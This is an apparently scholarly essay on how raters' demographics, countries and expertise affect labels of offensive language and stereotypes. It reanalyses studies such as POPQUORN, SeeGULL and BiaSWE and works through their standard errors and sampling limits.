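The gap is more than four times its standard error, which looks conclusive. That calculation would be right if 2,000 different people had each rated one comment, but the study has only 40 people. Averaging a person's 50 ratings removes most of the error but none of that person's general severity, so the averages have a variance of 0.36 + 0.64/50 ≈ 0.373. The standard error of the gap between two groups of 20 is then

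√(0.373/20 + 0.373/20) ≈ 0.19

The gap is now about the same size as its standard error. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with women being more severe, men being more severe, or no difference. More comments would hardly help, since the standard error would still be 0.19 if everyone rated a million of them. More people would help, and with 75 in each group it would fall to 0.10. (The example leaves out the group-by-item term, which would add further uncertainty for anyone who wanted to generalise to other comments.)

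Pei and Jurgens had included a term for items but none for raters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated their analysis of offensiveness with and without a term for raters. The estimated gaps hardly changed, but their standard errors grew by a factor of about 3.6:

| Group, and comparison group | Gap, items only | Standard error | Gap, items and raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
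| Women, against men | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Black, against Asian | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Hispanic, against Asian | −0.41 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| White, against Asian | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Aged 60–64, against 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Every trait that had been significant stopped being so, including the differences by race and age that Pei and Jurgens had emphasised. The groups may still judge differently, but the sample of 262 people, with some very small groups, was too small to tell. For example, the 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so Black raters might score comments as much as half a point higher.

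The same correction doesn't undo the other early findings, because those studies didn't treat several ratings from one person as if they came from different people. Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings in the 15-post study, so every rater counted once, and their analysis of 571 posts included a term for raters. Homan and colleagues included terms for both raters and conversations. The evidence from these studies does have other weaknesses.

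### What remained in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues then fitted larger models to four English-language collections: POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, *D3CODE* (with raters from several countries) and a large set of social media comments that Deepak Kumar's team published in 2021. The models included raters' traits and many features of the text, such as its length, its readability and the number of slurs. They also included combinations of two traits, or of a trait and a textual feature. With hundreds of possible effects, some would look important by chance, so the method pulls small and uncertain ones towards zero. The researchers say an effect "survives" if its 90% interval still excludes zero. An effect that doesn't survive may be real but too small or uncertain to meet this test.

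No rater trait remained a predictor on its own in POPQUORN or the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Most of the effects that remained concerned the text. In POPQUORN, for example, comments with more hateful or negative words received higher ratings. The number of hateful words affected older raters' ratings more than younger raters', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people.

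In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite patterns and could miss both. Hindu raters appeared to be lenient towards comments full of slang and misspellings, but this surviving effect was almost certainly an accident. More Hindus than usual had happened to receive such comments, and they tended to label them as not hateful.

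*D3CODE* has enough ratings per comment for Maurer and colleagues to split its raters at random into two similar halves and analyse each separately. One trait survived on its own in both halves, a questionnaire score for how much people care about protecting the vulnerable, which is a moral attitude rather than a demographic trait like age or gender. Other surviving effects combined country with age, social status or a belief in equality. About 40% of all surviving effects combined a rater's trait with a feature of the text. For instance, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. Only about 50% of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, although both had the same comments, instructions and mix of raters.

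The only traits that remained predictive on their own in all three samples from the Kumar collection were whether the rater was content to see that particular comment and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues conclude that attitudes to specific items may account for more variation than demographic categories. That is probably true but not very informative, because asking whether a comment should be removed is close to asking again how toxic it is.

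The combinations of traits and textual features are more interesting, but the evidence for them may be overstated. The models allow overall severity to vary from rater to rater, but treat everyone in a group as responding equally strongly to slurs. Some women will mind slurs about prostitution much more than others. Leaving out that variation repeats the original POPQUORN mistake on a smaller scale, because one woman's strong reactions to 20 such comments count as 20 pieces of evidence about women. Maurer and colleagues explain that including the variation was computationally infeasible. Each model already took four to twelve days to run.

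### One member and the group average

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from their group's average. White raters might on average be more likely than Black raters to call African American English toxic, even if many of them never do. In the invented example, even if the 0.2-point gap were real, a randomly chosen woman would rate more severely than a randomly chosen man only about 59% of the time. Gender would account for about 1% of the variation in ratings of any one comment.

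Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps predict individual ratings. They trained a model to learn each person's habits from about 112,000 ratings by 5,002 people in the Kumar collection. They then added the raters' gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they shuffled the raters among the groups at random, which kept the groups the same size but made membership meaningless. The model's predictions were not significantly better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones.

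This is a demanding test, because knowing a rater's gender can improve a model's predictions less if the model already has that person's ratings. The comments also covered many topics. Orlikowski and his co-authors expect group membership to matter more when the comments are about the group itself, as when gay raters judge homophobic remarks.

The later *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first of these difficulties by also testing the model on people whose ratings it had never seen. The study used five tasks, including offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN and safety ratings from DICES, with 2,614 raters in total. The researchers trained a language model on the texts alone, the texts with each rater's age, gender, race and education, or the texts with a number identifying the rater.

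For raters in the training data, demographic details improved the model's predictions somewhat, but the identifying number improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the number alone. The gains from demographic details came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as her name would. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on new raters, the details gave almost no improvement over the text alone, because the model had learned very little about groups as opposed to particular people.

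One explanation is that there was little to learn about groups. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each trait explained of raters' disagreement about the same item. No single trait explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two raters chosen at random gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and belonging to the same group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

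Differences between groups can matter even when they explain a small percentage of the variation. If two groups are the same size, a trait that explains 6.2% of the variation corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between their averages. Knowing a person's group helps little in guessing that person's rating, but anyone who wants the average view of each group has good reason to ask members of both, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average of many people while the difference between the groups remains. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues had language models predict ratings, information about raters' backgrounds did little to improve predictions for individuals but clearly improved estimates of how offensive the population as a whole found a text.

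Knowing a rater's background also helps predict labels more for some texts than for others. Almost everyone flags a threat to kill someone, whatever their age or politics. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, found that demographic information improved predictions of hate speech labels mainly for texts on which raters disagreed. It helped less when raters disagreed a lot in the training data, because the links between groups and labels were then too noisy to learn from. Cai and Zafarani recommend predicting from the text first and using the rater's background mainly when that prediction is uncertain.

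### What follows for gender

The evidence that the average difference is small is strongest for gender. When the model includes a term for raters, the 95% interval for the gap between women and men in POPQUORN runs from about −0.16 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale. A large average difference in either direction is therefore unlikely for comments of that kind, whereas a sizeable difference by race remains possible. Gender also did not remain a predictor on its own in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus.

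*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between women and men in how often they labelled tweets sexist, though one would expect gender to matter more in judgements of sexism. Women were only slightly more likely to apply the label, and their majority label matched men's for 74% of tweets. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels. The study did find significant differences by ethnicity and region, and African raters were much less likely than others to call a tweet sexist. But its breakdown of the variation doesn't separate out differences between individual raters, so the significance of these results may be overstated in the same way as in the original POPQUORN findings.

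However, women rated the anti-Black posts in the 15-post study more severely than men did, and may react more strongly to slurs about prostitution. So a research team that replaced half the men on a panel with women shouldn't expect the total number of flagged comments to change much, but might see changes in particular comments, especially those that insult women. To test this, the team would need many women and many such comments, and would have to decide beforehand which comments to examine. One woman would be too few, just as one Māori rater on the New Zealand panel was too few to test for an effect of ethnicity.

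Women can disagree with one another, and with men, even when the average gap between the sexes is near zero. Raters in POPQUORN disagreed a good deal (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29), but most of the disagreement was unrelated to gender. Researchers who want to represent the range of opinion therefore need equal numbers of men and women, and also enough of each to show differences in politics, moral attitudes and how severely individuals rate.

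### Offence and stereotypes

In nearly all of these studies, raters judged whether a text was toxic, offensive, hateful or unsafe, not whether it expressed a stereotype. The small average difference between men and women in POPQUORN therefore can't show whether they differ in recognising stereotypes about women.

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) measured the stereotypes that raters themselves hold. They asked American adults to rate a typical member of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and communists, for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The same people then used a definition they were given to decide whether each of 56 social media posts about those groups was hate speech. There were seven posts for each group, all of which expert raters had disagreed about. After removing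 people who failed checks on whether they understood the definition, the researchers had 857 raters, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans.

Raters who considered a group more intelligent labelled more of the posts about it as hate speech. Each point higher on the eight-point intelligence scale was associated with 3% more hate speech labels, or about 23% more between the lowest and highest scores. The statistical models accounted for differences between individual raters and between the eight groups, so a few strict raters, or one group with especially nasty posts, can't easily explain the link.

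The cause is uncertain. People may overlook attacks on groups they think little of, but a broader attitude, such as general hostility to a group, could explain both the low opinion and the leniency. One would then expect ratings of friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness to predict the labels too. The researchers combined those three ratings into a measure of warmth and found no significant link between it and the number of posts people labelled as hate speech.

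## Comparisons across countries: what counts as a stereotype where

Most of the raters in these studies lived in the United States and judged whether a text was offensive. Researchers who collect stereotypes from several countries usually ask whether people where the rater lives hold a certain belief about a group. A rater can say yes without sharing the belief or finding it offensive. One might expect a rater's country to affect these answers more than it affects judgements of offence, since people in Lisbon and São Paulo hear different jokes about social groups.

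### Who proposes a stereotype and who confirms it

For *SeeGULL*, language models proposed the stereotypes and people confirmed them. The researchers began with 100 known stereotypes about nationalities. Seventy came from a UNESCO survey, published in 1951, in which people in eight Western countries described various nations. The researchers gave GPT-3 and two other models a pair of examples at a time, such as "German, practical" and "British, domineering", and had them continue the list. This produced about 81,000 candidates, including some about American and Indian states. The researchers then kept about 1,000 candidates for each of eight world regions, choosing those most distinctive of one country.

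Three raters living in the region then judged each candidate. The researchers asked them to report what people commonly think, whether or not they agreed. At least one rater recognised a stereotype in 7,750 pairs of nationality and attribute, but all three did so in only 1,171. The researchers published every rating, so users can set their own threshold for agreement.

The examples given to a model influence what it proposes. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) collected stereotypes from people instead. The team recruited 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down as many stereotypes as they could think of from places where they had lived. The team translated each one into English and then into the other languages, and the speakers marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise it. The collection has 304 stereotypes and covers 37 regions. "Kids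 are pure at heart", contributed in Hindi, is marked as familiar in more than 30 of the regions. "Good kids don't cry" is familiar in France, India, Brazil, China and Uzbekistan, among other places.

Such counts make agreement look more global than the evidence warrants. Nineteen of the 37 regions are Arab countries, and the entry for "Good kids don't cry" lists "Arabic Countries" as a single item. If a few Arabic speakers answered for all nineteen, they could account for more than half the regions. The people who confirmed the stereotypes also wrote them and are co-authors of the paper. Most were middle-class men in their mid-twenties. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared, but the first participants received a list of topics that included gender twice, once alone and once combined with age.

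In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues combined proposing and confirming stereotypes into one task. Their 83 participants came from 15 countries, mostly in Latin America, and took part at a workshop or an online hackathon on language technology. Participants saw a pair such as "Brazil, make strangers feel like family" and scored from 1 to 5 how well known the association was in their region. They could then add another trait for Brazilians, or another nationality with the same trait. New pairs were immediately available for others to score, and the software prioritised pairs about the participant's own country or its neighbours. The study collected 4,789 associations. Most have only one rating, and 1,266 have two or more.

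"A known association" is a looser idea than a stereotype. The largest topic in the Latin American collection is food, with 792 entries, including the link between Chile and piscola (pisco mixed with cola), while negative traits have 338. The link between Cuba and Fidel Castro also counts, whereas *SeeGULL*'s raters were told to reject associations that were merely factual, so the two datasets' totals don't count the same thing. Asking local people turned up material that other methods had missed. By Ivetta and colleagues' measure of similarity, about 30% of the concepts in their collection had no close match in five others, compared with 11% for *SHADES*.

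### Stereotypes about one's own country

Whether people recognise a stereotype depends partly on whether it is about them. In the Latin American study, participants gave positive associations with their own nationality an average score of 4.27 out of 5, and negative ones 3.51. For other nationalities, the averages were 3.53 and 3.43. Ivetta and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to confirm unflattering ideas about their own group, and add that workshop participants may not have felt free to share everything. People may also hear fewer insults about their nation at home. Since the question was about the participant's own region, honest answers could then produce the same gap.

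*SeeGULL* offers a little evidence on this because it compares raters at home and abroad. For seven regions, the researchers recruited a second set of raters who lived in North America but identified with a nationality from the region. All three Indian raters in North America recognised the stereotype that Indians smell bad, and none of the three in India did. If national pride were the whole explanation, the raters in North America should have denied it too. They have probably heard it more often. People who emigrate may also differ from those who stay, in class or in how they feel about their country of origin.

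The raters abroad also recognised the stereotypes of Sri Lankans as good at cricket and the Nepalese as mountaineers, which no rater in the region did. Only raters in the region recognised the stereotypes of the Portuguese as seafarers and the Japanese as greedy. Both groups recognised the stereotype of Italians as gangsters. The researchers counted a stereotype as known when two of three raters recognised it. They report that at least 10% of the stereotypes were known only abroad and at least 10% were known in both places.

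Chance could produce much of that difference. Suppose 80% of people know a certain stereotype, both at home and abroad. At least two members of a three-person panel will then know it about 90% of the time. Two such panels will disagree on about 19% of stereotypes like this one, with about 9% counted as known only at home and 9% only abroad. If half of all people know the stereotype, the panels will disagree half the time. *SeeGULL* has no second panel from the same region, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect without any difference in culture. Chance is a less likely explanation when nobody on one panel knows the stereotype and all three people on the other do, though even that would happen about once in 64 items, in a given direction, for stereotypes that half of people know.

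The raters also lived in only a small part of some of the regions they represented. All the raters for South Asia lived in India, so "Nepalese are slow", which the researchers list as known only within the region, is something Indians report about their neighbours. The raters for the Middle East and North Africa all lived in Turkey, and two of them recognised "Iranians are cruel" as a stereotype. The comparison for Sub-Saharan Africa rests on seven people, three in Kenya and the rest in North America. They may know well what Kenyans think of Nigerians, but they are unlikely to know what Gambians think of Senegalese.

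The paper is unclear about where the people who scored the stereotypes for offensiveness lived. Its main text places them in North America, while an appendix places them in India and gives an Indian rate of pay. This matters more than it would for most datasets, because readers can't tell whose sense of offence the scores record.

### Two countries with one language

Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *SeeGULL Multilingual*, extended the method to 20 languages and 23 countries and collected 25,861 stereotypes. For Portuguese, Spanish and Bengali, they recruited raters in two countries per language. These ratings give the cleanest comparison of countries among these collections, because raters in both countries judged the same items in the same language.

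Raters in both Portugal and Brazil judged 1,138 items. At least two of three raters recognised 45.4% of these as stereotypes in Portugal and 74.6% in Brazil. With so many items, chance in which items were selected can't explain the 29-point gap, but chance in which raters were selected might. Some people say yes whenever an item sounds vaguely familiar, and others only when they can remember hearing it. If the Brazilian panel had more of the first kind, the gap would appear even if the two countries had identical stereotypes. The studies of offensive language have the same problem, because their thousands of ratings could make it easy to overlook how few people gave them.

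Individual items are more informative than the total. All three raters in Portugal recognised "Crimeans are thieves" as a stereotype and none in Brazil did, although the Brazilians said yes far more often overall. Three raters in Brazil but only one in Portugal recognised "Colombians like parties". A general readiness to say yes can't explain both results. Raters in Mexico and Spain also differed in both directions. Three in Mexico and none in Spain associated Guatemalans with being indigenous, which is unsurprising because Mexico borders Guatemala, while two in Spain and none in Mexico recognised a stereotype of Filipinas as slaves. However, Bhutani and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate differences, and they don't report how often two panels from the same country would show such reversals.

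### Three raters per country

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) studied judgements of sexism in three Arabic dialects. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect. Raters were told to label a comment sexist if it demeaned women, discriminated against them, reinforced stereotypes about them or justified harm to them. Two men and one woman rated each dialect, and all nine raters were between 20 and 31 years old.

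The raters split on 34.1% of the comments. The majority label was "sexist" for about 42% of all comments, and in more than two fifths of those cases one rater disagreed. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, since every rater got at least 95% of the hidden test comments right, and they repeated their own earlier label 93% of the time. But the test comments were clear cases, so they don't show what each rater counted as sexist in unclear ones.

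The majority labels also hid large differences between individuals. The three Egyptians called between 32% and 36% of their comments sexist, the Saudis between 37% and 49%, and the Moroccans between 33% and 55%. The Moroccans' range is wider than the gap between the Moroccan and Egyptian majority labels (49.2% and 34.5%).

Two kinds of model scored similarly against the same labels but tended to make different errors. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 against the majority labels, on a measure where 1 is perfect. AraBERT, a smaller model that Bazaid and Zubiaga had trained on the raters' labels, scored 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by calling comments sexist when the majority had not, while the trained models were more likely to miss sexism that was implicit or that prescribed roles for women. Of 89 comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged, 35 gave religious advice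 or advice about modesty, and all three raters had called 23 of those not sexist. These count as errors only if one accepts the panel's view that such advice isn't sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter Moroccan raters on 83% to 85% of comments and with the lenient one on 73%.

Each panel judged only comments in its own dialect, so the Moroccan panel's higher rate doesn't show that Moroccans see more sexism than Egyptians. The Moroccan comments may just have been more sexist. The researchers had also used a model to find likely sexist comments and oversampled them, so the overall rate depends partly on their sampling.

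Even if all nine people had judged the same comments, three per country would be too few to compare countries reliably. Suppose that how often people in one country say "sexist" has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is between the spreads in the Saudi and Moroccan panels. The average of three people then has a standard error of 10/√3 ≈ 5.8 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 8.2 points. A gap between countries would have to exceed 16 points to stand out clearly from chance, and the gap between the Egyptian and Moroccan majority labels is only about 15 points.

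Each panel had two men and one woman. That is too few women to show an effect of gender, and whenever the men agreed, the woman's answer didn't change the majority label. Nobody over 31 took part. The recruitment may also have made each country look more uniform than it is. In a first pilot round, raters only had to live in the country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the others'. Bazaid and Zubiaga then required raters to have been born in the country, live there and hold its nationality. This is a sensible way to find people who know the local culture, but it leaves out immigrants, returned emigrants and others who are part of the country and may judge differently.

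A panel of three is much better at showing that a stereotype exists than at showing how common it is. If two Brazilians independently report that people call Colombians party-goers, the idea very probably circulates somewhere in Brazil. If neither has heard it, it may still be common in another city or among older people. Similarly, three Moroccans who disagree about sexism are enough to show that Moroccans differ over it, but not to estimate how many hold each view.

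### Separating culture from language, platform and sampling

Country is hard to isolate even when language and platform stay the same, as one recent audit shows. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) collected 12,000 Reddit posts that contained stereotypes, in English, Spanish, French and German. Half the English posts came from Canadian forums and half from Australian ones, and the Spanish-language posts came equally from forums linked to Mexico and Spain. Six models, all now old, chose ten times between a stereotypical version of each post and one that reversed the stereotype. The score is 0 if a model splits its choices evenly and 1 if it makes the same choice every time. It averaged 0.279 for Australian posts and 0.220 for Canadian ones, and 0.329 for posts linked to Mexico and 0.301 for those linked to Spain.

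These numbers provide very little evidence about how Australians or Mexicans judge stereotypes. The posts differ in topic and wording as well as country, and Sun warns against reading the gaps as effects of country. A model that chose the reversed version ten times would also score 1, and one that flipped a coin would average 0.246. Sun's own raters might have shown something about national differences, but the study removed most of that evidence by keeping a post only if all three raters gave it the same stereotype label. They agreed on 87% of the German posts they judged and 47% of the Spanish ones. The study also compared the same groups in every country (women with men, White with Black people, and Christians with Muslims), so it left out stereotypes about indigenous Mexicans.

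The collections differ in how much they hold constant:

| Comparison | Same items? | Same language? | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SeeGULL*: region and North America | Yes | Yes, English | Who emigrates, and which country supplied the region's raters |
| Bhutani and colleagues: Portugal and Brazil | Yes | Yes | Individual raters' readiness to say yes, and local meanings of words |
| Mitchell and colleagues: 37 regions | Yes, in translation | No | Quality of translation, and how many regions one person answered for |
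| Ivetta and colleagues: 15 countries | Mostly not | Spanish or English | Which pairs each participant saw |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga: three dialects | No | No, separate dialects | Videos, topics and commenters |
| Sun: Canada and Australia, Mexico and Spain | No | Yes, within each pair | Forums and topics, and models make the choices |

The most important step is to give everyone the same items, because otherwise their ratings may differ only because the items did. Translation can still change the items. Mitchell and colleagues found that many languages have no equivalent of the English "guys", which can mean boys, men or a mixed group, so translators chose the nearest word. They also dropped "natural" from "natural blonde" because several languages lack the expression. Polish speakers who don't recognise a stereotype about "guys" may therefore be rejecting the translation rather than the stereotype.

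Using English everywhere avoids this, but a Turkish rater who can do paid work in English has probably seen more American films and websites than the average Turk, and may have picked up American stereotypes from them. A better way to measure the effect of language would be to randomly assign bilingual people in one country to a Spanish or an English version of the same items. Any systematic difference would then come from the language. Most participants in the Latin American study could have taken part, since 92% said they could read and write English.

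Bhutani and colleagues asked four language models which nationality had a certain trait, first in the language of the raters who had confirmed the stereotype and then in English translation. GPT-4 Turbo gave the stereotypical answer 43% of the time in the original languages and 34% in English, while Gemini Pro gave it slightly more often in English. All four models are old, but the results show that the language of a question can change the answer even when the content is meant to be the same.

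Moral attitudes, which vary within every country, may also explain some of the differences between countries. When Maurer and colleagues reanalysed *D3CODE*, a moral attitude was the only trait that predicted ratings by itself in both halves of the data; country did not. This finding doesn't show what share of the differences moral attitudes explain. To find out, researchers could estimate the gap between two countries, add each rater's moral scores to the model and see how far the gap shrinks. If it fell from 0.4 points to 0.3, moral attitudes would account for a quarter of it, provided that the questionnaire measured the same attitudes in both countries.

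## Comparisons of experts, lay raters and people with lived experience

Bias researchers often want expert raters, but they use "expert" for people with different qualifications. Some have academic training, such as linguists and lawyers. Some have practice with the labelling rules, having labelled hundreds of posts and had their mistakes corrected. Others have lived experience, such as being called a slur. Each qualification could change a rating for a different reason, and someone with one may lack the others.

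Practice mainly teaches raters what the researchers mean by their terms. For *StereoDetect* (2025), a dataset of stereotypes, an expert checked the trial labels of three master's students and told them which were wrong. Under the labelling rules, "People from Y community are always hardworking" counted as a stereotype rather than a neutral statement. A false statement that Crimean Tatars come from the Congo Basin counted as neutral because it contains no judgement of them. A sociology professor who hadn't read the rules might well mislabel the statement about Crimean Tatars.

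In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of judgements about harm from AI, raters who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated raters tended to give lower ones. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a panel of people who see a lot of online abuse could rate harm higher than the average rater, and a panel of professors could rate it lower, even if researchers call both panels experts.

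### Activists, community members and identity panels

An early study by Zeerak Waseem (2016) found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. The experts were feminist and anti-racist activists, so their expertise probably came from a mix of study, politics and personal experience. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes the amateurs as more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist, which assumes the activists were right. The activists may have recognised jokes and reclaimed words that amateurs mistook for abuse, but they may also have had a narrower idea of hate speech. The paper also cites a later finding by Thomas Davidson's team that software trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white Americans.

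*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared how community members and graduate students labelled 1,851 tweets with pictures from people linked online to a Chicago gang member who had died in 2014. The two community members were African American, and one was an outreach worker for a violence prevention organisation. The two students were in social work, one African American and one white. All four labelled every tweet for aggression, loss and substance use.

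The community members marked 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets as aggressive, while the students marked only 2.9% and 4.8%. The two groups' rates for loss and substance use were much closer, so the community members weren't just more willing to apply labels in general. In interviews, they explained that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows membership, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. They also recognised several faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. This is a clear case of epistemic advantage, because anyone could check these facts with other people who know the area.

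Knowledge may not explain the whole gap, however. Patton and colleagues point out that a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the community members know, whereas the students may have been wary of confirming stereotypes about Black teenagers. The students had also spent a week observing Twitter users and labelled 100 practice posts, with instructions to consider alternative readings. The researchers gave the community members no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn theirs. The groups therefore differed in training, practice, experience and stake, and each had two people.

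In a much larger study, Goyal and colleagues had three panels of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One panel was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was a general panel of people who were neither. Each panel gave every comment five ratings. All the raters were between 18 and 35 and had passed the same screening test, so age and basic understanding of the rules varied less than in the Chicago study.

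The overall differences were small. The general panel's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ panel's. If the LGBTQ panel called 20% of comments toxic, the general panel would call about 19.3% toxic. The general and African American panels did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest gap was for threats, where the general panel's odds were 0.714 times the African American panel's. The researchers seem to have entered each rater's identification number as an ordinary variable, which doesn't give each person a separate baseline. This makes even the small gaps less certain.

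On about 12% of comments, a specialised panel's average differed from the general panel's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Goyal and colleagues stress that 71% of these comments mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the averages were identical. But the researchers had chosen two thirds of all the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people, so 71% is only slightly above the share in the whole dataset. Chance also affects the averages, because each panel gave only five ratings per comment. If individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two panels drawn from the same population would differ by a point or more about 11% of the time. Ratings of bland comments probably vary less, but this study, like *SeeGULL*, had no second panel from the same population for comparison.

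The ratings of some individual comments do suggest a real difference in interpretation. All five general raters, and none of the five African American raters, flagged a sarcastic remark that an attacker was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist. The pattern was reversed for a comment hinting that a news story had left out the race of a black killer and his white victims. Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the comments with the largest gaps, so they don't show how often the panels differ.

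### Experts who wrote the rules

In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) compared their own expert labels with those of paid raters. They judged whether each of 248 titles and comments from banned Reddit forums inappropriately targeted a person or group. Five raters from a pool of about 400 people, nearly all British, judged each conversation.

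The three experts agreed with one another more than the paid raters did, with an average kappa of 0.58 against 0.36. The experts flagged 134 items on average, compared with 141 for the paid raters. The paid raters' majority labels matched the experts' final labels with a kappa of 0.58, as high as the agreement between individual experts. Practice is a likely reason for the experts' consistency, since they had written the rules and refined them over several rounds of discussion. The comparison is not evidence that a single paid rater was less accurate, except in the sense of departing from the experts' rules.

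Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025), in *BiaSWE*, recruited seven experts, including a historian, an anthropologist, a finance scholar and staff of a women's lobby and an anti-discrimination agency. Two to four of them judged each of 450 posts from a Swedish internet forum. For 334 posts (74%), everyone who judged the post agreed on whether it was hate speech, although the paper reports almost two-thirds. The experts unanimously flagged 172 posts, and at least one expert flagged 288. A developer who accepted any single expert's vote would therefore remove 67% more posts than one who required unanimity.

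The experts also helped to write the definition of misogyny, which includes "thinking that equality and feminism have gone too far". Someone who holds that view could apply the definition correctly but would probably not have written it, so the choice of experts affected the labels before anyone had read a post. The experts shared this definition and discussed early disagreements in a workshop, but they were unanimous on only 139 of the 243 posts that at least one of them called misogynistic.

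### The missing comparison of disciplines

No published study appears to have asked linguists, social psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists to judge the same items under the same instructions, with enough people from each field to compare the fields. Mixed panels are not a substitute for such a study. Tomar and colleagues, for example, deliberately chose a computer scientist with a doctorate, a linguist with a master's degree and a master's student, but with one person per field, any difference between the linguist and the computer scientist could just be personal.

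For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues took 100 English posts that crowdworkers had labelled hateful towards women or immigrants, and asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology and European law whether the people who wrote them could be prosecuted. All three said yes for only 4 posts under Greek law, 8 under British law and 9 under Italian law. This doesn't show that lawyers see less hate speech than other people, though they may well do, because the crowdworkers judged whether the posts were hateful and the legal experts judged whether they were crimes, which hateful posts need not be.

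The experts with legal training also disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.19 for Greek law and just over 0.4 for the other two. Two of the experts saw no clear racial motive in a tweet that called for deporting "them all" and building the wall. The third judged it prosecutable after considering the political climate and the reference to the Mexican border. Korre and colleagues suggest that the instructions should have specified whether to consider such context.

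Expert panels usually differ from lay panels in more than their discipline. Professors tend to be older than crowdworkers, activists care more about the outcome, people with different politics may choose different fields, and researchers who label their own data know the rules unusually well. Some of these differences are easy to reduce. The raters for *HateBR* (2021), a collection of Brazilian Instagram comments, all had a doctorate or were working towards one, but the researchers chose both liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, and residents of two regions. To find out what the doctorates changed, they would also have needed a lay panel with the same mix. (All the raters were women, so gender could at least have been held constant.)

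To isolate the effect of discipline, a study could recruit 75 people from each of the four fields and 75 graduates in an unrelated subject such as chemistry. The groups would have the same mix of ages, genders, politics and personal experience of abuse, and nobody would have labelled data before. Everyone would judge the same 50 items and answer separate questions about whether a stereotype exists, is offensive, does harm or breaks the law. If people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, as in the earlier invented example, the standard error of the gap between two fields would be 0.61 × √(1/75 + 1/75) ≈ 0.1 points.

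The researchers would also randomly choose half of each group to practise with the rules. Roß, Rist and colleagues used a simpler version of this design in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*. They asked two groups of internet users to judge potentially hateful messages and showed only one group a definition first. The larger study would measure how the fields differ without practice and whether practising with common rules removes the difference.

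Even this design couldn't separate the effect of studying a discipline from differences between the people who choose it. Researchers could try to do so by testing students at the beginning and end of their degrees. Suppose law students flag 30% of the items in their first year and 22% in their last, while chemistry students go from 30% to 27%. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, legal training accounts for a fall of five percentage points.

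### Deferring to the people affected

One reason to defer to people with lived experience is their knowledge, as with the hand signs in Chicago. Another is fairness, since they suffer most when a system leaves abuse online or deletes their own conversations. But members of a group often disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. These are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. The researchers recruited 21 raters from communities that had reclaimed the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word. Each rater judged 100 posts containing one of these words.

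Agreement was low on every question. Krippendorff's alpha for whether the word was derogatory ranged from 0.19 for the n-word to 0.33 for the b-word. When the raters assumed the post's author belonged to the group, alpha for whether software should report the post as hate speech was 0.20 or lower for all three words. One person read a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another read it as nonsense.

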